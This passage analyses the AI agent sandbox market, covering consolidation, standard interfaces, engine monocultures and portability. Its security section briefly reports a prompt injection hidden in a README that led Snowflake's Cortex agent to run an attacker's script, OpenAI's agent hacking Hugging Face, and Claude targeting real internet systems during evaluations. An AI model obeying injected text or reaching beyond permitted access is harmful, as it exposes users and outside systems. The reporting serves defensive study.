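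The example also assumes fixed demand, but demand for sandboxes is growing fast. Nexithon Technologies puts Daytona's average monthly net retention at 135%, so existing customers spent about a third more each month. Some of that increase could be work moved from other providers, but growth this fast looks more like new use. A hosted product can also reduce duplication by replacing sandboxes that developers would otherwise build themselves. Cloudflare argues for its own sandbox by saying that many developers are combining virtual machines and containers on their own. It has an interest in saying so, but the many home-made sandboxes described earlier support the claim.

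Builders also learn what works from rival designs. wal.sh found that Docker's sandbox placed the user's keys inside the sandbox, where hostile code could read them. Deno's cloud sandbox gives the code a placeholder and substitutes the real key only in requests to approved addresses. wal.sh found no finished local tool that did the same, but microsandbox now does it on a laptop. Upstash and Freestyle also keep keys outside the sandbox. These similarities do not prove that anyone copied Deno.

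Companies learn from their own failures too. Freestyle began building an interface for development servers around March 2025, after talking to companies that make AI app builders. Less than a year later, it told customers to move to virtual machines, according to its *Deprecating the Dev Server API* (2026). Cloudflare's *Deprecating Sandbox SDK features* (2026) announces the removal of several features that newer ones had replaced or that few customers used.

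### Signs of consolidation in 2026

William Abernathy and James Utterback's theory of dominant designs, set out in *Patterns of Industrial Innovation* (1978), treats this kind of crowding as a normal stage. In a young industry, nobody knows which features users will value most, so many firms try different designs. Once one design becomes standard, firms compete more on price and efficient production, and many leave the industry. One of the paper's examples is the Douglas DC-3 airliner of the 1930s, whose basic design manufacturers refined for about fifteen years until jets arrived.

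Hosted sandboxes may be approaching a standard design, a Linux virtual machine that starts quickly, pauses when idle and resumes from a saved copy. Blaxel, Freestyle, Railway and Depot all sell something close to this. Upstash Box pauses in a similar way but uses containers. Laptop sandboxes and language runtimes are still quite different, so each job could eventually have its own standard design instead of one for the whole market.

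Several companies are already no longer independent. Besides Ona, OpenAI has taken on Cirrus Labs, which made Tart, a tool for running virtual machines on Macs. Cirrus Labs (2026) said its team would work on infrastructure for agents, and it closed its software-testing service on 1 June. Baseten bought Blaxel in September for an undisclosed sum (Dina, 2026).

When Deno's team joined Cloudflare in October, Deno said it would shut down its hosting service, Deno Deploy, after six months. Deno had introduced its sandbox as a service on Deno Deploy, so the sandbox will probably close too unless Cloudflare moves it. Similarly, Meta took over the team behind Conductor, a harness tool for running several coding agents at once, and Conductor scheduled its cloud version to close on 20 November.

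Runloop, which rented out sandboxes for coding agents, is closing. Şahin cites Runloop's documentation, which promised existing customers support until 13 November and directed them to three other providers. Şahin is not a neutral source, because Upstash also wants those customers. Runloop and Blaxel had each raised about $7 million in earlier rounds. Daytona has raised $91 million in total, and Modal raised $750 million in its latest round alone. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but their cases are consistent with a shake-out that starts among the smaller firms.

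There is less evidence on prices. In October Freestyle admitted in a published comparison that its rival Boat.dev was cheaper, and promoted its own stability and networking instead. Upstash's free memory also suggests price competition. Neither example is a price cut, though, and a low introductory price may not last.

Some companies have adopted another builder's runtime instead of writing one. According to microsandbox's list of users, the Chinese AI developer MiniMax uses the runtime for self-hosted agent sessions in OpenAgentCore, and Athena Intelligence runs its agents' sandboxes on it. Such adoption would be the clearest sign of a maturing market if it became common, but so far the only evidence for it is the vendor's own list.

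Meanwhile, companies keep launching new sandboxes. In July, *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (Dotson, 2026) reported a launch by the AI search company Perplexity, and Railway and Depot followed in September and October. Acquisitions do not always reduce the number of products. Blaxel's sandbox will continue, and Baseten plans to build another on the same technology. So a shake-out among independent companies began in 2026, but the number of sandboxes has not yet clearly fallen.

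### Telling experiments from waste

A product is not a waste just because it shuts down. Ryan Dahl, who created both Deno and Node.js, the older program for running JavaScript outside a browser, agreed with the decision to stop developing Deno's runtime. *Deno is joining Cloudflare* (Willison, 2026) quotes him asking, "Why reimplement Node? It works." He thought slightly better speed, security or ease of use did not justify a separate runtime. Many sandbox builders could ask the same question about their own products.

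But Willison's favourite part of Deno was its permission system, which lets a user specify the files and network addresses a script may reach. People who never used Deno now have a similar system in Node.js, although it can only turn network access on or off.

A new sandbox is more likely to be a useful experiment if it tries something that existing products do not, if others can see the result, and if its customers are doing work they could not do before. The last condition matters because the excess-entry argument applies most strongly to firms that take their customers from rivals. Another Linux microVM with the usual features and private code would do badly on all three.

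Other builders can sometimes use what a company leaves behind. Cirrus Labs stopped charging for Tart and promised a more permissive licence, so others can keep using it. Runloop had what Şahin calls a custom hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Other builders will learn little from it unless Runloop publishes the code.

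## The view that agents should share an interface and a few tested engines

Supporters of convergence want to agree on common parts now rather than wait for a shake-out among sandbox companies, which may leave fewer products but wouldn't ensure that the survivors work alike or isolate code well. They want a common interface, so that an agent can request a sandbox and run commands in it the same way whoever supplies it, and they want builders to rely on a few well-tested engines. A common interface would mainly save repeated work, while the case for shared engines is mainly about security.

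### The comparison with home-made cryptography

In ATechGuy's thread, a user called rvz wrote that building your own sandbox is no different from building your own cryptography, "which is absolutely not recommended". Programmers learn early not to invent their own ciphers. Applied to sandboxes, the argument has four premises:

1. The code is easy to get wrong.
2. The mistakes do not show in normal use.
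3. Code that many experts have attacked for years has fewer mistakes.
4. Such code is available and does what the builder needs.

There is good evidence that isolation is easy to get wrong. Willison describes a case from March 2026 involving Cortex, the data company Snowflake's agent. Its developers had listed `cat`, a command that prints files, as safe to run without asking the user, but they had overlooked a shell feature that lets one command contain another. The security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in a repository's README, and the agent ran a `cat` command that downloaded and executed a script from an attacker's server. Snowflake has since fixed the flaw.

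Failures can also stay hidden for months, because a leaky sandbox runs an agent's commands as well as a secure one does. Weak encryption is similarly hard to notice because its output looks as scrambled as that of strong encryption. After OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six, the earliest from April, in which Claude had targeted real systems on the internet. The prompt had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner.

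The value of long testing is plausible but harder to measure. Amazon has run Firecracker under its Lambda service for years, whereas almost nobody has tried to break a weekend project.

The comparison with ciphers fails because ready-made sandbox code may not do what the builder needs. Everyone needs the same thing from a cipher, so experts can publish one design with test cases and any program can use it unchanged. With a sandbox, somebody has to decide which files, addresses and commands each task requires. varshith17's agent needed SSH but not `rm`, and no expert could have known that in advance.

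Most sandbox builders reuse an engine, so the risk lies more in how they use it than in the engine itself, as when a programmer picks a good encryption library but leaves the key next to the data. For example, OpenAI's agent used sandboxes rented from Modal during the July incident. Modal's chief technology officer said that a customer had published an address where anyone on the internet could run code in its sandboxes, and that Modal's own isolation had held.

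ChatGPT had a similar gap. It shows generated web pages inside a browser sandbox, which billions of people rely on. Researchers at Parameter Labs found that such a page could send a message to the surrounding ChatGPT page, which inserted the contents as HTML. After several more steps, they could steal private data from any signed-in user who opened a shared link. A better-tested engine would not have helped in either case.

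A weak sandbox is also more useful than a weak cipher. In Develeap's story, Claude Code deleted a home directory. A rough container script would have prevented that, because nobody was trying to get around the script. A microVM does not share the host's kernel, so it is harder to escape than rvz suggests in writing that, with a full operating system running, "you are one libc function away from a sandbox escape" (libc is the library through which most programs make kernel requests).

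The analogy is therefore a good argument against writing a new engine, but it applies less to policies and connecting code, where most of these failures happened. A shared interface could help there if its maintainers wrote the difficult parts once, such as the check on who may send commands into a sandbox.

### OpenSandbox, from request to deletion

OpenSandbox is a direct attempt at a common interface. The Chinese technology company Alibaba released it in late 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced on 22 October that it had become a foundation project. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation and looks after shared agent software, including the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools. Alibaba's Xiaobin Xu said Alibaba did not want OpenSandbox's future to depend on a single company. Manik Surtani, the foundation's technology chief, put it more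 bluntly, calling a protocol owned by one vendor "private property" (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

Each provider uses different API requests to create, connect to and delete sandboxes, so an agent written for one provider has to be changed to work with another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026), this matters more now that software requests sandboxes in the middle of a task instead of waiting for an infrastructure team to prepare them. If every harness and evaluation platform also defines its own requests, developers have to keep rebuilding the same connection to sandboxes.

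OpenSandbox's protocol has four written specifications, which PyTorchKR's *Docker와 Kubernetes를 같은 API로 다루는 에이전트 샌드박스 OpenSandbox, AAIF 프로젝트로 합류* (2026) lists:

- The lifecycle interface creates, inspects, pauses, resumes, copies and deletes sandboxes.
- The execution interface runs commands and code, handles files, and measures processor and memory use.
- The diagnostic interface returns logs and events.
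- The egress interface changes the rules for outgoing traffic while a sandbox is running, and manages stored credentials.

Suppose a developer wants an agent to clone a repository, install its packages and run its tests. The agent's harness first requests a sandbox through one of OpenSandbox's software libraries, specifying a container image (a saved set of files to start from), resource limits and network rules. The lifecycle server checks the request and passes it to the backend the operator has configured. The Docker backend creates a container directly, while the Kubernetes backend creates a workload and the resources it needs on a cluster.

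The server creates the sandbox in the background, so the harness waits until the sandbox is running. A program called execd runs inside each sandbox and carries out the agent's work. When the harness sends `git clone`, execd runs the command and streams back the output. It installs the packages and runs the tests in the same way, and it can keep a shell open between commands. To send these requests, the harness looks up an address for execd and connects to it directly or through a proxy or gateway, bypassing the part of the server that creates and deletes sandboxes.

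When the tests finish, the harness sends a delete request. If the harness has crashed, the server deletes the sandbox once its time runs out. An operator can also configure OpenSandbox's server to keep sandboxes until someone deletes them.

The agent sends the same requests to either backend, but its code may be isolated very differently. OpenSandbox has recently added a sandbox type based on Firecracker, so a request might create a container on one server and a microVM on another. The server also has a faster network mode in which sandboxes share the host's network, and an operator can turn off the key that callers normally need. Two services can therefore look the same to an agent even if one is much easier to attack.

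The software also has trouble under load. OpenSandbox advertises a creation time of 64 milliseconds, which is the median for one request at a time on two machines that already had the necessary files. PyTorchKR reports that only 51 of 100 requests succeeded when 20 were made at once.

### Two other designs

Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes project that Amazon's Sandman team tested, standardises sandboxes for clusters. Its developers launched it at a conference in Atlanta in November 2025, according to *Kubernetes Agent Sandbox*.

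Kubernetes runs software in pods, each holding one or more containers. Its usual tools suit groups of pods, such as identical copies of a web server, but an agent needs a single pod that keeps its name and files and can sleep for hours between tasks. Kubernetes (2026) acknowledges that operators could get this by combining three existing kinds of object, but calls managing those combinations for large numbers of agents "an operational nightmare".

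Agent Sandbox adds one new kind of object, called a Sandbox. The operator describes the sandbox, and a controller program creates it, pauses and resumes it, and deletes it at a scheduled time. Starting a new pod takes about a second, so an optional extension keeps a pool of pods ready. The Sandbox object does not define how to run a command or edit a file inside the pod. Agents connect through the project's Python and Go libraries or through their own software.

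Agent Sandbox leaves isolation to other software. Its *Overview* names gVisor and Kata Containers as suitable engines; Kata Containers runs containers inside small virtual machines. The project's *Documentation* calls the depth of isolation "a deployment choice". The simplest example in the overview specifies an image but no engine, so on a typical cluster it would produce an ordinary container. The developers supply a stricter template, with gVisor and tight network rules, as a separate example.

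Willison's external sandboxes, published in November 2026 with the AI lab Prime Radiant, are for a developer's own computer. The agent runs on the developer's Mac as usual but sends its commands to a sandbox server on the same machine, which runs them in Linux. Willison kept the agent outside the sandbox so that it could not modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and so that the boundary would be easier to audit. Fly.io's Sprites instead run the agent inside the sandbox.

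One of the three prototypes emulates a whole PC in WebAssembly and needs only Node.js, another uses Apple's container software, and the third uses QEMU. All accept the same requests from Claude Code, Codex or Pi. They block the network by default, and an optional proxy allows access to chosen addresses and adds credentials without exposing them to the agent.

The common protocol cannot make a harness use the sandbox. Willison's command for starting Pi also turns off Pi's built-in tools, which could otherwise run commands directly on the Mac. Claude Code and Codex each need their own setup.

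Users may also weaken the boundary. O'Shei (2026) points out in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution* that real projects often depend on local databases and internal services. If the sandbox cannot reach them, tests fail, and developers are tempted to keep loosening the network rules until little isolation remains.

| | OpenSandbox | Agent Sandbox | Willison's external sandboxes |
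|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | one machine or a cluster | Kubernetes clusters | the developer's computer |
| What it standardises | lifecycle, commands, files, logs, network rules | a sandbox's name, storage and lifecycle | requests from the agent to a local sandbox |
| What it leaves open | backend and strength of isolation | strength of isolation and how commands run inside | engine and how each harness connects |

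None of the three fully solves recovery after a crash. Fussell (2026) argues in *Kubernetes Gave AI Agents a Place to Run* that restoring a sandbox is not enough to stop an agent from repeating actions. An agent that emailed a customer just before the crash might send the same email again. Preventing that requires a separate record of what the agent has already done.

### The container precedent

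Containers went through a similar stage. In March 2013 Docker released its container software, which soon became the usual way to package server programs. CoreOS, a start-up, announced a rival format in December 2014. In June 2015 the two companies and others founded what became the Open Container Initiative, under the Linux Foundation. Docker contributed its format and the code for runc.

The initiative standardised how to package a program with its files, and how to start, stop and delete a container made from that package. It published the first full versions of both specifications in July 2017, more than four years after Docker's launch. A specification for distributing packages followed in 2021. Companies could still compete on tools for building containers and managing large numbers of them.

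The initiative also didn't require a particular engine. gVisor and Kata Containers isolate code quite differently from runc, but both can run standard container images, so developers can choose an engine in Agent Sandbox without repackaging their software. This compatibility is the best evidence that a common interface can make stronger isolation easier to adopt.

The timing is less encouraging for OpenSandbox. The initiative's founders started with a dominant product and had seen how people used it for two years. OpenSandbox joined its foundation about a year after its release, and no agent sandbox is nearly as dominant as Docker was in 2015.

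In ATechGuy's thread, verdverm doubted that a separate sandbox standard would emerge, partly because the container standards are already widely used, and expected many reimplementations and more attempts by AI companies to lock customers in. The container standards cover part of what a sandbox standard would need to, but they have no equivalent of OpenSandbox's interface for changing network rules and managing credentials during a task.

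### Objections to standardising now

An early standard may lock in a design that turns out to be wrong. Google backs Agent Sandbox, which gives each agent a pod, and had called it a "standard" that supports several engines. Google's *Sandboxing Untrusted AI Agents at Scale* (2026) now argues that pods suit programs that run continuously, whereas agents spend most of their time waiting. Google has therefore introduced Agent Substrate, which manages agents without giving each one a dedicated pod. Anyone who had built on pods as the permanent unit for agents faced an alternative from the same company within a year.

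Agent Sandbox's developers have partly allowed for this. They keep the basic Sandbox object small and put newer features, such as the pool of ready pods, in extensions that can change faster. The interface is still marked as beta, so they can revise it.

A common interface may also be limited to what every product supports. The Agentic AI Foundation says OpenSandbox's shared operations cover what Docker and Kubernetes have in common. Someone who chose Freestyle because it can copy running machines, or Daytona because it supports Windows, might have to bypass a common interface to use the feature they are paying for. Optional features would help, but each agent would then have to check which ones a provider offers and handle any that are missing.

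Sandboxes that share an interface can still differ in how they behave and how well they isolate an agent. *Run Any Coding Agent in a Sandbox, With One chat() Call* (Tuzlak, 2026) describes a single interface for Docker, Daytona, Vercel and Cloudflare in TanStack AI, an open-source library for building AI applications. Developers can change provider by editing one line, but isolation, logins and saved copies then work differently. The interface also includes a "local process" option, meant for quick development, that runs the agent on the developer's own machine. The same one-line edit can therefore move an agent from a microVM to almost no isolation, so developers need to check separately that the agent is as safe after a move as it was before.

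Standards are meant to reduce the number of sandbox projects, but they can also add to it. Another shared project, OpenKruise Agents, manages the lifecycle of agent sandboxes on clusters. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also hosts Kubernetes and is part of the Linux Foundation, announced a new version in November (*OpenKruise Agents v0.6.0*, 2026). Counting those already described, that makes at least six shared interfaces or managers in little more than a year.

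These projects do not all compete directly. Agent Sandbox, Agent Substrate and OpenKruise Agents manage sandboxes inside a cluster, while OpenSandbox and TanStack AI give applications a way to request one. An application could use a request interface on top of a cluster manager, much as programmers use Docker's commands without dealing with runc. Duplication is more worrying among interfaces that do the same job, because every harness and provider has to choose one or support several.

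### Who has adopted them

Agent Sandbox has the clearest outside use. Google sells a version on its cloud, and *GKE Agent Sandbox Cuts RL Cold-Starts to Seconds* (Cross, 2026) reports that the French AI developer Mistral runs it in production. Its Python library works with the coding agent OpenHands and with NVIDIA's training software, NeMo Gym. In Google's own tests, Agent Sandbox cut the wait for a new sandbox from 45–85 seconds to 1–9 seconds. NVIDIA's OpenShell also uses the core Sandbox object on Kubernetes, but Amazon's team uses its own Sandman.

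OpenSandbox has a foundation behind it but less visible adoption. In its two announcements, the foundation names no organisation that uses OpenSandbox, apart from Alibaba, its creator. TanStack AI supports several well-known providers, but its own developers wrote the adapters, so the providers have not necessarily agreed to a standard. Willison's instructions cover three popular agents, but the sandboxes are prototypes only a few weeks old.

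The largest model developers have not committed to any of these interfaces for their own sandboxes. Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the Agentic AI Foundation a project on the day the foundation announced OpenSandbox, but Anthropic's was a format for agent instructions and OpenAI's was an interface to language models. Four weeks later, OpenAI published *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), which includes guidance on building on Codex's own sandbox. Anthropic had offered its sandbox code for others to build on a year earlier. Both companies seem willing to share, but each is offering its own design.

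Builders have gone further towards sharing engines, mostly without a formal agreement. On 5 November Google donated gVisor and Agent Substrate to CNCF. *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* (Bradstock, 2026) says the foundation had accepted both into the "CNCF Sandbox", its entry level for new projects, which has nothing to do with isolation. The donation should give other companies more say in gVisor, which many of them already depend on.

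## The view that variety protects against a common failure

As more products adopt gVisor or Firecracker, a single flaw in either engine can expose more users at once. Security specialists call this shared dependence a monoculture, after the farming term for growing a single crop. Some of them prefer to have many different products, even if builders duplicate one another's work.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known case against software monocultures. It was about Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate had more than 97% of the market. Two worms, Nimda and Slammer, had attacked millions of Windows machines. A worm copies itself from one computer to the next, and the next one was very likely to run the same software.

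Geer and colleagues pointed out that spare copies protect against random breakdowns, because a second server can take over when the first one's disk fails. They don't help against an attack that works on every copy, so an organisation needs different software to protect against that. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces, so that other companies' products could replace its own.

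The trade association that published the report had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the company's antitrust case, although it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Slammer is also a mixed example, because slow updating was partly to blame. Microsoft had fixed the flaw six months before the worm appeared.

The argument applies to sandboxes only if many users depend on the same code, an attacker can reach those users, and the alternatives do not share the code's flaw. It also fails if having more products makes each one worse, for instance because the same few experts have to check them all.

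An attacker would find it harder to reach every sandbox than it was to reach every Windows computer. A flaw in a sandbox is useful only to someone whose code is already running inside it, so an attack would not usually spread from one sandbox to the next. But agents in many different sandboxes install the same popular packages, so one malicious package could reach many of them. The argument for variety depends most on whether different sandboxes share the same flaw.

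### An example with ten products

Suppose ten sandbox products have equal numbers of users, and each engine has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If all ten products share one engine, there is a 10% chance that every user is exposed at once.

If each product has its own engine and the engines fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

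| Engines | Average share of users exposed | Chance that anyone is exposed | Chance that at least half are exposed | Chance that everyone is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, shared by all | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Three, independent, with equal use | 10% | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Ten, independent | 10% | 65% | 0.16% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten, with a common weakness | 10% | 58% | 2.1% | 2% |

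The average share is 10% in every row, so variety does not make a typical user any safer. It makes a disaster that affects everyone less likely, but small ones more frequent. That is better for a government, or for an insurer that covers many of the users, but worse for a company that uses all ten products, because it would have to deal with a serious flaw in most years.

In the last row, the ten engines share a dependency that has a 2% chance of a flaw each year, and each engine's own flaws bring its total risk to 10%. This raises the chance that everyone is exposed from one in 10 billion to 2%, and adding more engines with the same dependency would not lower it.

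### Whether separate programs fail separately

Engineers tried to make software versions fail independently long before agent sandboxes existed. In N-version programming, several teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. If failures were independent and each version failed on one input in a thousand, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million.

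Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student worked separately to write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. After every program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted version.

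Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight failed together. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

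The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults appeared at both universities.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested one small problem and that the result might not extend to others. They also thought N-version programming could still help, though less than the theory predicted. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately.

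In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, which is closer to how people now build many sandboxes, including SideKernel. The agents combined five harnesses with 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of their 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs failed on the same two of the specification's 15 conditions, where many calculated the wrong circle around three points.

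Variety still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that voted. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419. Voting could not remove the remaining failures because it cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote all three. If many builders use the same model to write their sandboxes, the sandboxes may be less different than they look.

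None of these experiments involved sandboxes, and random inputs are easier to survive than the worst input an attacker can find. But sandbox builders repeat one another's mistakes. Docker and E2B each left keys where the agent's code could read them, and Amazon and Anthropic each found internet access where there should have been none. Separately written code gives some protection, but much less than one would expect from the third row of the table.

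### Which products share an engine

Products that share an engine also share their most important code, the code that enforces isolation. The 22 sandboxes in Prasakis's table use several types of isolation, but the table doesn't show how many share an engine, because it lists most of the 12 with a separate kernel only as "microVM", a type of isolation that several engines provide.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, identify the engines of five products they tested, and manveerc (2026), in *AI agent sandboxing in 2026*, covers several hosted services. The table combines this information with the engines already mentioned for other products.

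| Isolation software | Products that use it |
|---|---|
| Firecracker | E2B, Vercel Sandbox, Cloudflare's sandbox, Fly.io's machines, DeepSeek's microVMs |
| gVisor | Modal, Northflank, Google's hosted Agent Sandbox, claude.ai, Tencent's training sandboxes |
| runc | Daytona's default sandbox, Amazon's Sandman |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Arrakis |
| libkrun | microsandbox |
| Apple's virtualization software | SideKernel, CodeRunner |
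| Seatbelt, on Macs | Claude Code, Codex, nono, Fence, Agent Safehouse |
| Landlock or bubblewrap, on Linux | Claude Code, Codex, nono, Fence, Landrun, OpenShell |

Northflank also offers Kata Containers, and Daytona offers them to customers who ask for stronger isolation. Hosted services can change engines without announcing it, so some entries may be out of date.

Four of the eight services in the table that rent sandboxes to customers use Firecracker. That matches the 50% limit that Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems, but their limit was on the share of computers, and a count of services is a poor measure of that. Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day, which could easily be more than several of the smaller services combined.

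Laptop tools are at least as concentrated. On a Mac, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents both depend on Seatbelt, and so do three of the four sandboxes in Prasakis's table that use operating-system rules. These products have different policies and interfaces, but a serious flaw in Seatbelt could affect all of them.

Different engines can also share a dependency. On Linux hosts, Firecracker, Kata Containers and libkrun all use KVM, the kernel's built-in support for virtual machines. A flaw in KVM could therefore expose products in separate rows of the table. The last row of the ten-product example shows this kind of common weakness.

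### How a kernel flaw affects each type

Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) published in the 24 months to 20 May 2026. They found 11 across five engines: four in runc, three in gVisor, two each in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, and none in libkrun. The Linux kernel had about 3,500.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in danger. The kernel is much larger than any of the engines, and a sandboxed program cannot reach many parts of the kernel, such as drivers for hardware that the machine does not have. A low count can also mean that few people have looked for flaws, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov think is the most likely explanation for libkrun's zero. But if only one in a hundred of the kernel flaws mattered to a container, there would still be about 35, three times the total for all five engines.

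How much a kernel flaw matters depends on which kernel the agent's code can reach:

- **Containers and operating-system rules:** These share the host's kernel, so if an ordinary program can trigger the flaw, code in the sandbox may be able to take over the host, unless the sandbox's rules block that part of the kernel.
- **MicroVMs:** A flaw in the virtual machine's own kernel gives an attacker control of the virtual machine, but getting to the host takes a second flaw, in the engine or in KVM. The operator has two kernels to keep up to date.
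- **gVisor:** Its own process may make only 84 kinds of request to the host's kernel, whereas a container in Daytona's default setup can make more than 400.

Two recent flaws in vsock, a channel between virtual machines and their hosts, affected different sandboxes differently. According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, both flaws affected runc containers directly, but microVMs only through the kernel inside the virtual machine. They hardly affected gVisor, because it does not pass on that type of request.

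How many sandboxes a single flaw exposes also depends on the host's operating system. On a Linux machine, a serious kernel flaw could expose seven of Prasakis's 22 sandboxes: Landrun, nono, Fence, Yolobox, AIO, OpenSandbox with its default settings, and Daytona's containers. On a Mac, the same flaw would not affect nono and Fence, because they use Seatbelt and Apple's kernel. Yolobox and AIO run inside a Linux virtual machine on a Mac, so an attacker who exploited the flaw would still have to escape the virtual machine to reach the Mac itself.

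The engines' own flaws are the best evidence of real variety. Each of the 11 flaws affected only one engine, and their consequences differed. All four in runc could help code escape to the host, whereas gVisor's three leaked information or gave an attacker more power inside the sandbox. Firecracker had two escape-type flaws and Cloud Hypervisor had one, though nobody had published a complete escape using any of them.

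There are also signs that different projects struggle with the same problems. The most serious flaws in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor were in code that imitates hardware for the virtual machine. Three of the four serious flaws in runc became public on the same day in November 2025, and all three resembled mistakes that its developers had fixed before.

### How much variety a few engines would keep

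The more than forty agent sandboxes rely on far fewer isolation mechanisms, so a flaw in one mechanism could affect many products. The main mechanisms are the Linux kernel for containers and rules, the microVM engines with KVM beneath them, gVisor, Apple's isolation software, and the language runtimes. A new product that uses one of these adds variety only in its own code. That variety is useful because most of the known sandbox failures happened in such code, but users would not lose much protection if builders wrote fewer engines.

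In the ten-product example, with the same 2% common weakness, the yearly chance that at least half of all users are exposed is 10% with one engine, 3.9% with three and 2.1% with ten. Going from one engine to three therefore gives about three-quarters of the reduction that going to ten would give.

Having fewer engines could also make each one safer. Suppose that experts work on three engines instead of ten, and that this halves each engine's yearly risk to 5%. If the three are independent, the average share of users exposed falls from 10% to 5%, and the chance that everyone is exposed is one in 8,000. The halving is an assumption, and nobody has measured how much extra testing lowers the risk of a serious flaw in a sandbox engine.

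These figures also assume that each engine has an equal share of the users. If 80% of users were on one engine, a flaw in that engine would expose most users, however many alternatives existed. The engines also need to be different in kind. Firecracker and gVisor give better protection as a pair than Firecracker and libkrun, which both depend on KVM.

An operator can also get some of the benefit of variety on its own by putting one kind of isolation inside another, as DeepSeek does with its containers. Hostile code then has to get through both layers to reach the physical computer. Unlike a choice of ten products, this makes the individual user safer if the two layers do not share a flaw.

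Developers can also make copies of the same program differ from one another. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code in this way to make it more resistant to worms. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer felt vindicated by Microsoft's direction but still considered the monoculture just as risky. Scrambling makes it harder to reuse one attack on every copy, but if a program's rules mistakenly allow access, every copy still allows it.

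The monoculture argument therefore supports keeping several engines in wide use, but it gives little support to having dozens of sandboxes. It also fits well with a common interface. Geer and colleagues wanted published standards alongside their 50% limit, because users who cannot switch gain little from having alternatives. If a serious flaw appeared in gVisor, a company could switch to Firecracker only if its agents would run there.

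## How hard it is to move an agent between sandboxes

Moving an agent to another sandbox is harder when every harness needs separate code to connect to each sandbox. H harnesses and S sandboxes then need up to H × S integrations. With one shared interface, each harness and each sandbox needs only one integration, for a total of H + S. For 10 harnesses and 20 sandboxes, that is up to 200 integrations without the shared interface and 30 with it.

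A twenty-first sandbox would need 10 more integrations without the shared interface and one more with it. Rival standards reduce the saving. If each of the 30 projects had to support three shared interfaces, they would need 90 integrations instead of 30.

These totals are upper limits, because nobody needs every pair. A developer who works in a terminal may need no connecting code, since the harness can run inside the sandbox like any other program. Companies that build agents into their own products have a bigger problem, and Tuzlak describes them as maintaining "a matrix of glue". The totals also don't measure how much work each integration takes, which depends on how much the sandboxes differ.

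### One task in four sandboxes

Suppose an agent is working on a web application on a developer's Mac. It needs the project folder, a port where the developer can view the application, access to OpenAI's servers but no other sites, an OpenAI key, and a way to keep the packages it installs.

The table shows how to provide these in four microVM sandboxes. The commands come from Prasakis's paper, Docker's documentation, microsandbox's *Sandbox commands*, superhq-ai's *shuru*, and the SmolVM help text reproduced by Pilot, a distributor of the tool.

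| Step | Docker Sandboxes | microsandbox | SmolVM | Shuru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount the folder | automatic for the current folder | `-v ./app:/app` | `-v ./app:/app` | `--allow-host-writes --mount ./app:/app:rw` |
| Open a port | `sbx ports dev --publish 8080:3000` | `-p 8080:3000` | `-p 8080:3000` | `-p 8080:3000` |
| Restrict the network | rules set with `sbx policy` | `--net-default deny --net-rule "allow@api.openai.com"` | `--allow-host api.openai.com` | `--allow-net --allow-host api.openai.com` |
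| Supply the key | `sbx secret set openai` | `--secret` | `--secret-env` | `--secret` |
| Save the state | `sbx template save dev dev:v1` | `--name dev` | `smolvm machine create --name dev` | `shuru checkpoint create dev` |

For a developer leaving Docker Sandboxes, only one of the changes is a simple renaming:

| Step | microsandbox | SmolVM | Shuru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount the folder | different: file permissions do not carry over | different: file permissions do not carry over | different: discards the agent's changes by default |
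| Open a port at launch | renamed | renamed | renamed |
| Open a port later | missing | missing | missing |
| Restrict the network | different: on by default | different: off by default | different: off by default |
| Supply the key | different: attached at launch | different: code inside can read it | different: attached at launch |
| Save a running sandbox's disk | missing | missing | missing |

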